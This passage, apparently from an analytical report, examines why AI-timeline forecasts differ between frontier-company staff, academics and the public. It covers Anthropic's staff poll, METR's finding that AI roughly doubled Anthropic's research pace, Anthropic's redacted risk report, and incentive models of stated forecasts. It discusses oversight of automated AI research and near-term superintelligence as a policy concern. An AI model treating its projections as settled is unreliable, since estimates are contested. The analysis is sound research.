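This probably has little effect on the headline date. Suppose that people in industry make up 30% of those who did not reply. They then make up about 18% of those who did, and about 28% of everyone invited. If they expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, restoring them to their proper share would move the average date by about one year:

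(0.28 − 0.18) × 10 years = 1 year

This kind of correction works only for people on the invitation list. Giving more weight to the industry researchers who answered does not help if they publish freely and the missing ones work on secret models, because the two groups may think differently.

People who start a survey but don't finish it can also inflate the response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318, or 5.3%, finished it. They offered no payment, whereas AI Impacts decided to pay everyone after a pilot test found that people offered $50 replied much more often.

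Some people may not answer surveys because their employer does not allow them to discuss future capabilities. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can show that industry staff reply less often, but not how many of them wanted to answer and could not. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers at all.

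Surveys may also attract people with strong opinions about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, since people who are optimistic about a field may be more likely to be in the sample. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in its invitations, and only 7.6% of its 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. That is reassuring about bias but less so about the quality of the forecasts, since most came from people who had not thought a great deal about the question.

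### What a survey of organisation size would need

A survey that could isolate the effect of size would have to sample from staff lists rather than lists of papers. It would need to cover frontier companies, large technology firms without frontier models, universities, and both well-funded and poorly funded start-ups. Respondents would report their organisation's headcount and funding, how much computing power they can use, and whether they can try unreleased models. Without all of this information, a finding that people in large organisations expect AGI sooner could equally be due to funding or to access to computing power or unreleased models. Including Safe Superintelligence would be especially useful for separating the effects of headcount and funding, because it has about 50 employees and billions of dollars.

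Everyone would have to answer the same question in the same few weeks. The researchers could still use both answer formats, as long as they assigned them at random within each type of organisation. They would also need to record where people had studied, to separate its effect from the employer's.

The sample would have to be large. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the estimated effect of working in academia was 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.174 from roughly 296 forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a survey needs a standard error about 2.8 times smaller than the effect, or 0.031. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the number of respondents required is

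n ≈ 296 × (0.174 / 0.031)² ≈ 9,300

This is more than three times the size of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. About 850 respondents would be enough to find a bigger effect, such as one group expecting a wait a quarter shorter than the other (for instance, 30 years instead of 40). Both figures assume the same mix of workplaces and the same spread of opinion as in 2019.

They also assume that colleagues form their opinions independently, which is doubtful. A thousand replies from OpenAI would describe OpenAI precisely but would still cover only one large organisation. Very few companies train frontier models, so even if everyone at all of them replied, a survey could not fully separate the effect of size from the habits of those particular firms.

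Confidentiality would be hardest to guarantee in the smallest organisations. In a start-up with 50 staff, a job title and joining year may identify someone, so the researchers would have to publish results for groups of similar organisations and withhold individual answers from employers.

Finally, the same people would need to be surveyed again after they change jobs. If a researcher's forecast for human-level AI moved from 2045 to 2032 within a year of their joining a frontier company, while former colleagues' forecasts did not change, the new workplace would be a likely cause. A forecast that was already 2032 before the move probably would not have come from the new workplace.

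## What staff inside AI companies expect

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own employees, including staff whom surveys of published researchers miss. It also commissioned a poll of the American public with most of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compares the answers. The questions cover AI's capabilities and economic effects. None is directly about when AGI will arrive, but some come close.

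### The two polls

Anthropic ran its internal poll from 9 to 12 August, and 1,334 people from every department answered. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August and weighted the results to match the adult population. The capability questions covered eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, according to Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Respondents said when they expected AI to be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use AI for it.

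| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
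| A task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Anthropic staff expected AI to do most of their work, but NDTV reports that 95% also thought the company's headcount would grow within a year.

Staff also estimated how much of the work AI could do in building a frontier model. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, the median answers were 51% today, 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030.

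Even the last figure leaves people with an important role. Suppose that AI does its share instantly and that people take as long over the rest as they would without AI. If AI does a share *s* of the work, the most it can speed up the whole project is

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

This gives a factor of about 2 today, 5 at the end of 2027 and 20 in 2030. The median answers therefore imply that model-building in 2030 will be at most ten times faster than it is now, and the real gain would be smaller because training runs take time. That would be a huge change, but it would not mean that AI could build its successors alone.

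The staff's median estimate of 51% is difficult to check. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the company's own published measure of how much AI contributes. By that measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. The staff median falls between these two figures, which is plausible if people counted part of the shared work as AI's. But leading a piece of work differs from doing a share of it, so the company's measure neither confirms nor contradicts the staff's estimate.

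### Similar views of today's AI

Staff and the public roughly agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thinks AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study as a skilled professional would. For 2027, that share rises by about 65 percentage points among staff and about 13 among the public.

TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models were enough to explain the gap, the groups should also disagree about how capable AI is now. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the insider explanation, in which the public expects less only because it does not know what AI can already do. It is weaker against other versions, because someone who has watched several generations of models develop inside a company could agree with an outsider about today's systems and still have better evidence about how fast they are improving.

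The groups also disagree about how much time AI saves now. Among people who use AI at work, AI company staff were more than twice as likely as other Americans to say that a suitable task, such as summarising a document, took a quarter of the time or less with AI. People can misjudge their own productivity, but if these self-reports are even roughly right, staff experience the same technology quite differently from the public, which could affect what they expect next.

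Two groups can also give similar average answers for different reasons. An engineer may say that AI can publish a study today because they have seen a model run experiments, while someone who has never used a model may say the same because they have read that AI can do anything.

Part of the disagreement about the future is over whether AI will ever do these tasks, rather than when. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults said AI would never do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. If 40% of adults thought AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery, then the 39% who expected one by 2030 were 65% of those who thought it possible. Among people who thought it possible, the gap between staff and adults would then be 26 to 28 points, about half the 52-point gap between all staff and all adults.

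Staff and American workers seem to disagree much more about AI than about economics. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. IT之家 reports that most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected it to be no higher than about 8%. The rate was 4.2% at the time of the report.

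Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, compared with actual growth of 2.2% the previous year. Nobody in either poll gave these growth rates as a forecast. Park notes that beliefs about time savings contributed more to the difference than any other answer, so the two groups would probably still expect quite different economies even if they agreed on when AI would reach each capability.

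### How much occupation and use explain

Anthropic's staff do not have typical jobs, and they use AI far more than most people. Many American workers are drivers, carers or mechanics, whose work a language model cannot easily take over. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's staff with people outside the company who do technical work and use AI regularly.

On average, American workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, only five points more than workers in general. Those among them who used AI regularly expected 40%. The share of the gap between American workers and Anthropic staff that this accounts for is

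(40 − 28) / (75 − 28) ≈ 26%

About three quarters of the gap remains. Anthropic's respondents also included lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, so the company's high average can't be simply because everyone there is an engineer.

Regular use of AI is associated with a larger difference on the capability questions. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks. The share was 56% among those who used it regularly at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. The difference between the two groups of Americans is about 40% of the difference between those who had never used AI and the staff.

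These fractions are rough and could be too high or too low. "Computing, engineering and science" includes civil engineers and laboratory chemists as well as programmers, so comparing Anthropic's programmers only with other programmers might explain more of the gap. On the other hand, high expectations may come before use, because people who already think AI will be powerful have more reason to start using it.

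Answers to a quiz on Anthropic's website suggest that people interested in AI can have high expectations without working at the company. In September, 23,075 people in 146 countries filled in the quiz, a shorter version of the questionnaire. Their answers implied growth of 12.5%, closer to the staff's 17.1% than to the public's 5.4%. These people had chosen to visit an AI company's website and answer questions about AI and the economy, so their answers are weak evidence of what people in general expect.

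The other group is Claude's users, whom Anthropic began surveying in April 2026 (*Economic Index June 2026 report*, 2026). The Decoder's headline on the results was *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, whereas the average American worker expects AI to handle 28% by 2030. Anthropic describes users' expectations about the pace of progress as "strikingly consistent" across groups, regardless of experience. If experience made people expect rapid progress, the more experienced users should have expected more of it. The result fits better with the idea that people are already optimistic when they start using Claude, though a short period of use might also be enough to change someone's mind.

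### Weaknesses of the comparison

The study's biggest limitation for understanding how institutions affect timelines is that it compares one company with the general public and has no separate group of academic AI researchers. Machine learning professors know how models work and may use them every day, but they don't work for a company that sells them. If their answers were close to those of Anthropic's staff, expertise would explain most of the gap, whereas if they answered like other technical workers, the company itself would matter more.

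Anthropic's staff may not be typical of people at frontier companies, either. A company whose chief executive gives such early dates could attract employees who agree with him or persuade those it already has, so it would be a mistake to apply the 91% figure to Google DeepMind or Meta.

The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these answers out. Staff could skip questions but could not answer "don't know". This difference does not change the main result. If 21% of the public had chosen "don't know" on the Nobel question, counting them all as not expecting a discovery by 2030 would lower the public figure from 39% to about 31%, and counting them all as expecting one would raise it to about 52%, which is still far below the 91% for staff.

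Non-response among staff is harder to assess. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in December 2025, so unless it has shrunk since then, fewer than half answered. The most enthusiastic employees may have been the most willing to take part. But the company as a whole would match the American public on the Nobel question only if those who did not answer were more sceptical than the public, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work there.

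Morning Consult recruited its respondents from an online panel that people join voluntarily. The panel excludes adults who do not use the internet, and weighting by age or income cannot fully correct for this. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The rise is too large to be due to chance in polls of this size, but it narrowed the gap with staff by only about a tenth.

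Finally, Anthropic was asking its own staff about the future of its product, and employees may hesitate to tell their employer that they doubt its central claim. The company was also planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and a poll in which nine out of ten employees expect Nobel-level discoveries is useful publicity for such a sale. But the expectation of 12% unemployment is much less flattering, and Sacher and colleagues state repeatedly that the answers are not company plans or official forecasts. Most employees probably meant what they said, though they could still be wrong.

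Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the study's five authors, gave a different reason for publishing it. According to IT之家, he told Business Insider that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, so changes inside the company may show what will happen elsewhere. If he is right, ordinary American workplaces will use AI in early 2028 roughly as Anthropic did in August 2026, and the average worker's estimate of 28% by 2030 is probably too low. But Anthropic can reorganise its work around its own product much more easily than a hospital or a bank can, so other workplaces may be much further behind.

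### An earlier survey of engineers

Anthropic previously surveyed 132 of its engineers and scientists about how AI was affecting their jobs. Inc. Russia reports that these employees had begun to hand over up to 20% of their routine, clearly defined tasks to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Without Claude, they would not have started about 27% of the projects they completed with it, because the work would have taken too much effort for too little return.

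Some of the engineers feared that AI would eventually make their work unnecessary, and others worried about losing the skill to write and check code, so people who expect rapid progress may not welcome it. The reported results include no dates for when AI would replace these employees, so they cannot show whether the staff's timelines shortened between this survey and the larger one.

### Leaders, signatories and other staff

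Public statements by chief executives are poor evidence of what their employees think, because executives speak to investors, customers and governments, while an employee answering a poll has a smaller audience. At Anthropic, the executive and staff views are at least compatible. By 2025 Amodei had given a forecast of two to three years, which is not far from the 2030 date by which most of his staff expect a Nobel-level discovery.

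Staff elsewhere have mostly expressed their views in private conversations and petitions, which are harder to interpret than polls. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, The Irish Times used accounts from a dozen employees to report on discussions among staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Six of the people interviewed said that some workers were urging executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that his company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

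These accounts concern risk and pace, not dates. Someone who wants a pause probably thinks dangerous capabilities could arrive soon, but someone who expects them in 2040 might also want a pause if safeguards would take ten years to build. Employees organising for more caution also have more reason than their colleagues to speak to a journalist.

A much larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but a signatory could support the request without sharing that belief.

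The signatories' comments vary widely. Shengjia Zhao wrote that frontier laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", which doesn't commit her to a timeline. The list also includes both leaders, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and other staff. It would therefore be a mistake to count the signatures as 1,171 forecasts of early AGI, or to assume that everyone who did not sign expects it later.

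Polls at several companies would be much better evidence, particularly if they used the questions Anthropic has already published. Adding the AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence would allow a direct comparison with academics. An outside organisation would need to run the polls. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic already plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could also ask staff for their timelines.

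## The case that insiders see more

Employees of a frontier AI company can know how well unreleased models perform, how the latest training runs are going and what the company plans to build next. Outside forecasters usually know none of this. If this inside information suggests faster progress than the public record does, employees may predict earlier dates for human-level AI because they have better evidence.

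In the six months before November 2026, Anthropic built three models that it had not yet released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Outsiders who made forecasts that autumn were therefore relying on older models than some Anthropic staff were already using.

Unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. An outsider who sees every model four months late should still have a forecast that is off by only a few months if they get the trend right, but misjudging the trend can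 put it off by many years.

One way to test the insider explanation is to give outsiders inside access and see whether they change their minds. The non-profit METR did something close to this in 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including:

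- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past gains in the efficiency of training methods
- the computing power used for training
- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

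The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before) ≈ 1.9

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. After also considering the confidential evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

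METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still be progressing somewhat faster than before without that help:

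2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, which suggests that AI played a large role in it. But people still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

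METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms. It found no major obstacle, but it changed its view several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work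 harder to check.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged pressure on its independence, because it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Anthropic also controlled part of the scope, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled the question, though. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Two people with the same inside access could therefore reasonably give different dates for human-level AI.

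An Anthropic risk report from August shows more directly how public and private information can differ. The company had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

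METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a November filing for its stock market listing that it had now crossed the threshold.

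Someone who read only the public version in August would have underestimated the pace of progress. Anthropic's private estimate would have corrected this without completely changing the picture, because "not yet by a factor of two" is literally consistent with 1.97.

### Who changed their minds

METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. By the end of the project, most of those who worked on it believed that the pace had roughly doubled, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some disagreement remained within the team.

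According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A doubling means at least three times as much extra progress as he expected. After reading the assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and now thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was much more likely within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, now puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

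These reactions support the insider explanation, since people who learned more about the inside of a frontier company moved towards its employees' views. But they come from a few people who already studied AI's risks closely. A machine learning professor who expects human-level AI in the 2060s might read the same document and change their forecast much less.

It is also unclear how much of the surprising information was secret. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check part of METR's result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

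Zvi finds it surprising that people were surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating. Many outsiders had apparently heard the claim and discounted it because of who was making it. They took it more seriously when METR, which does not sell AI, reached a similar conclusion. Some of what looks like insiders having more information may be outsiders not trusting what insiders tell them.

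### Has progress really doubled?

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the benchmark scores imply progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His objection is compatible with METR's conclusion about computing power, because computing power can grow at a steady average rate over several years even if much of the increase comes in one large run.

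Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the benchmark scores were only the part left unredacted. METR has also said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to Ord, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

METR also obtained a figure of 1.4 in a separate analysis that included models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models' early scores were too low, so part of the later rise was the company catching up with its rivals. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The first possibility matters a good deal for timelines, because the date of human-level AI depends on how fast the best models improve, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than that.

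The index covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions that messier work may not have accelerated as much. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

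The industry as a whole was not slow during that period, though. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the original index, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Outsiders could see this earlier acceleration in public data, and most of METR's comparison period comes after it.

Benchmarks can also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that mathematics scores had not accelerated much, even as AI was beginning to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

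### Misjudging one's own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

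The two figures do not strictly conflict. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/12)

This equals 2 when *s* is about 55%, so employees could be right about the tasks they do with AI even if the company moves only twice as fast.

They could also be wrong about those tasks. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who had each contributed to a large open-source project for several years. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes the method. The developers listed jobs they needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

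Before starting, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The jobs took 19% longer with AI, but after finishing, the developers still believed it had saved them 20%. The trial was small, and the confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, but both of the developers' estimates were speedups, well outside that range.

The size of the error is useful for judging other self-reports. The developers thought that a job took 0.80 times as long with AI, when it actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of

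1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.5

An error of this size can make a slowdown look like a clear improvement, but it would reduce Anthropic's self-reported factor of 12 only to 8. If there were no gain at all, company staff would have to be much worse judges than these developers. That is possible, because the trial did not test claims this large or people who work for the company selling the tool.

The models have also improved since the trial. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for developers who returned from the original study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits. METR still thinks that AI from late 2025 probably sped up open-source developers. The experiment missed some of the developers and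 tasks that may benefit most, so the true gain could be much larger.

The early trial therefore doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. Its more lasting result is that people can be confidently wrong about whether a tool helps them. METR has applied this lesson even to staff answers that supported a reassuring conclusion. When Anthropic cited an internal survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

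A randomised trial with AI researchers would be much more informative than further polls. The Decoder reports that METR would like to see the same researchers work with and without AI. Such an experiment is hard to organise because a frontier company would have to ask some of its most valuable employees to work without their main tool part of the time.

### Faster work and faster progress

Even an accurate measure of how much work people hand over to AI would not show how much sooner the next model arrives. For example, Anthropic reports in its essay *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

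Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from this figure how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done overall. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

His reasoning depends on how much the rest of the job limits the coding. If every project needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, then that work limits how many projects a person can finish. When it takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. A reader of Kwa's analysis makes this point in a comment. An eightfold increase means that one of three things must be true:

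- Other work took up no more than an eighth of the time to begin with.
- Researchers now use extra code in place of other work, for instance by running many quick experiments where they once thought carefully about one.
- Much of the extra code is worth little.

Kwa's assumption about quality excludes the last possibility, and it is the easiest part of his argument to doubt.

*My picture of the present in AI* reaches a far lower estimate by accounting for the other inputs to AI progress. It starts with engineers working 1.6 times as fast, but engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, and algorithmic progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. The resulting estimate is that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

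METR's method avoids this chain of assumptions because it measures how fast the finished models improved. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for most of the increase, estimates as low as 1.2 no longer fit Anthropic. But insiders at different companies do not all see the same evidence, and those estimates could still fit other companies. The same essay suggests that Google DeepMind probably gained much less from AI because its models were worse at coding and research, although its staff may have been using Anthropic's.

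### How much of the gap this could explain

A rough calculation shows how much METR's result could matter to an outside forecaster. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave 2042 as their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence, 16 years after 2026. If they had assumed steady progress and then learned that it had permanently become *r* times as fast, their new date would be

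2026 + 16 / r

| Speed-up | Remaining wait | New date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12.3 years | 2038 |
| 1.4 | 11.4 years | 2037 |
| 2 | 8 years | 2034 |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 2031 |

Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast of two to three years points to about 2028, 14 years before the survey's date. A lasting doubling would remove eight of those years. Eight years is a generous estimate of what inside information could explain, because it assumes that gains on well-specified tasks at one company carry over to every task in the survey's definition, including surgery and truck driving, and that the respondents had not already allowed for some acceleration. But if AI keeps speeding up its own development, the remaining wait would shrink further.

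The order of events is a bigger problem for the insider explanation. Company leaders were already giving early dates when Anthropic's acceleration began in about October 2025, so they cannot have based those dates on observing it. They may have foreseen it from internal plans and early training results, but only their record of past forecasts can help show whether they did.

Inside information better explains the August 2026 poll of Anthropic's staff. By then employees had seen about ten months of faster progress and were using models the public did not have. They agreed with the public about what AI could already do, but they had reason to expect the next few years to go faster than the last few.

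Insiders' early access to models explains less of the disagreement between frontier researchers and academics about whether current methods can reach human-level AI. An academic who thinks a conceptual breakthrough is missing could accept every number in METR's assessment and still expect progress to stall before human-level AI. Anthropic's staff know more than this academic about the models the company will release in 2027, but they have not seen a human-level system either.

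## The case that employers and funders reward some forecasts

People can earn money or prestige from a forecast of human-level AI long before anyone can check it. Someone who predicts in 2026 that it will arrive in 2035 may raise several rounds of investment or win a professorship before then, whereas a forecast of next year's inflation can be checked within about a year. If employers and funders prefer some dates to others, published forecasts could differ between institutions even when the forecasters privately agree.

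### What each institution stands to gain

Every kind of institution has reasons to favour early dates and reasons to favour late ones:

| Institution | Reasons to give an early date | Reasons to give a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Investors pay more for a breakthrough that seems close, and ambitious researchers want to work on it | Governments may regulate sooner, and investors may sue over a promise that fails |
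| University groups | A technology that is about to matter attracts students, grants and press coverage | Colleagues respect caution, and some remember how funding fell after earlier promises failed |
| Small start-ups | Backers want a return within a few years | Backers must believe that the leading companies' method will fall short |
| Safety organisations | Donors and governments respond to urgent problems | A predicted date that passes uneventfully costs credibility |

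A frontier company's investors and regulators see the same news, so it cannot easily tell one group that AGI is near and the other that it is far off. The balance between the two pressures can also change. A young company seeking its first large investment has little to fear from regulators, but one about to list its shares has to defend its claims in legal documents.

Academics can argue that AGI is far away but that narrower kinds of AI will soon transform medicine or industry, which makes their field sound important without sounding reckless. Professors who lack the computing power to train large models also have a reason to hope that scale alone is not enough to reach AGI.

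A start-up that bets on a new method has to persuade investors that the method could produce human-level AI and that the current method won't get there first. Suppose the founder thinks the new method could succeed by 2033. Investors have little reason to fund the start-up if the leading companies will reach human-level AI by 2030 with the current method, so the founder has to argue that the current method will take until, say, 2045 or will never succeed. If a survey asks only when human-level AI will arrive, the founder will answer 2033, which is later than Amodei's forecast but earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2042. Investor pressure can therefore make a start-up much more sceptical of current methods than OpenAI is without making its overall forecast especially late.

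Safety organisations may also talk about early dates for planning reasons unrelated to donations. If human-level AI arrives soon, there will be less time to prepare, so it can make sense to plan for 2030 even when 2045 seems more likely. Outsiders may then mistake the planning date for a forecast.

### One belief, two forecasts

A simple model shows how incentives could change a published date. A forecaster privately expects human-level AI in *m* years and publicly states *f* years. Departing from the private view has a cost, such as discomfort or the risk of embarrassment later, which grows with the square of the distance. Each year in the stated forecast also costs the forecaster an amount λ in lost rewards. The forecaster picks *f* to minimise

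(f − m)² + λf

The slope of this expression is 2(f − m) + λ, which is zero at the minimum, so

f = m − λ/2

Suppose a person expects human-level AI in 12 years. At a company that rewards early dates, with λ = 8, this person says 8 years, because the total penalty is 4² + 8 × 8 = 80 for that forecast and 8 × 12 = 96 for the honest one. In a department that rewards late dates, with λ = −8, the same person says 16 years. If both statements date from 2026, the company appears to expect human-level AI in 2034 and the department in 2042, although both forecasts come from the same belief.

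A reader who sees only the stated date cannot work backwards to the belief, because the equation has two unknowns. A forecast of 8 years could come from any of these people:

- someone who expects 4 years and works where late dates pay (λ = −8)
- someone who expects 8 years and has no stake in the answer (λ = 0)
- someone who expects 12 years and works where early dates pay (λ = 8)

If company leaders' dates for human-level AI turn out to be consistently too early, that record alone will not show whether the leaders believed them. Economists often test whether forecasters are rational by looking for patterns in their errors. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that these tests have little power to distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one for whom errors in one direction have worse consequences than errors in the other.

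Changes in a forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. If λ stays the same, any change in *f* equals the change in *m*, however biased both forecasts are. For example, when Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast earlier after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, his incentives had presumably not changed that week. This reasoning is riskier when a chief executive moves a date closer just before a share sale, because the sale may have changed the executive's incentives.

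How much the forecaster cares about accuracy also matters. If a weight *a* multiplies the squared term, the result becomes

f = m − λ/(2a)

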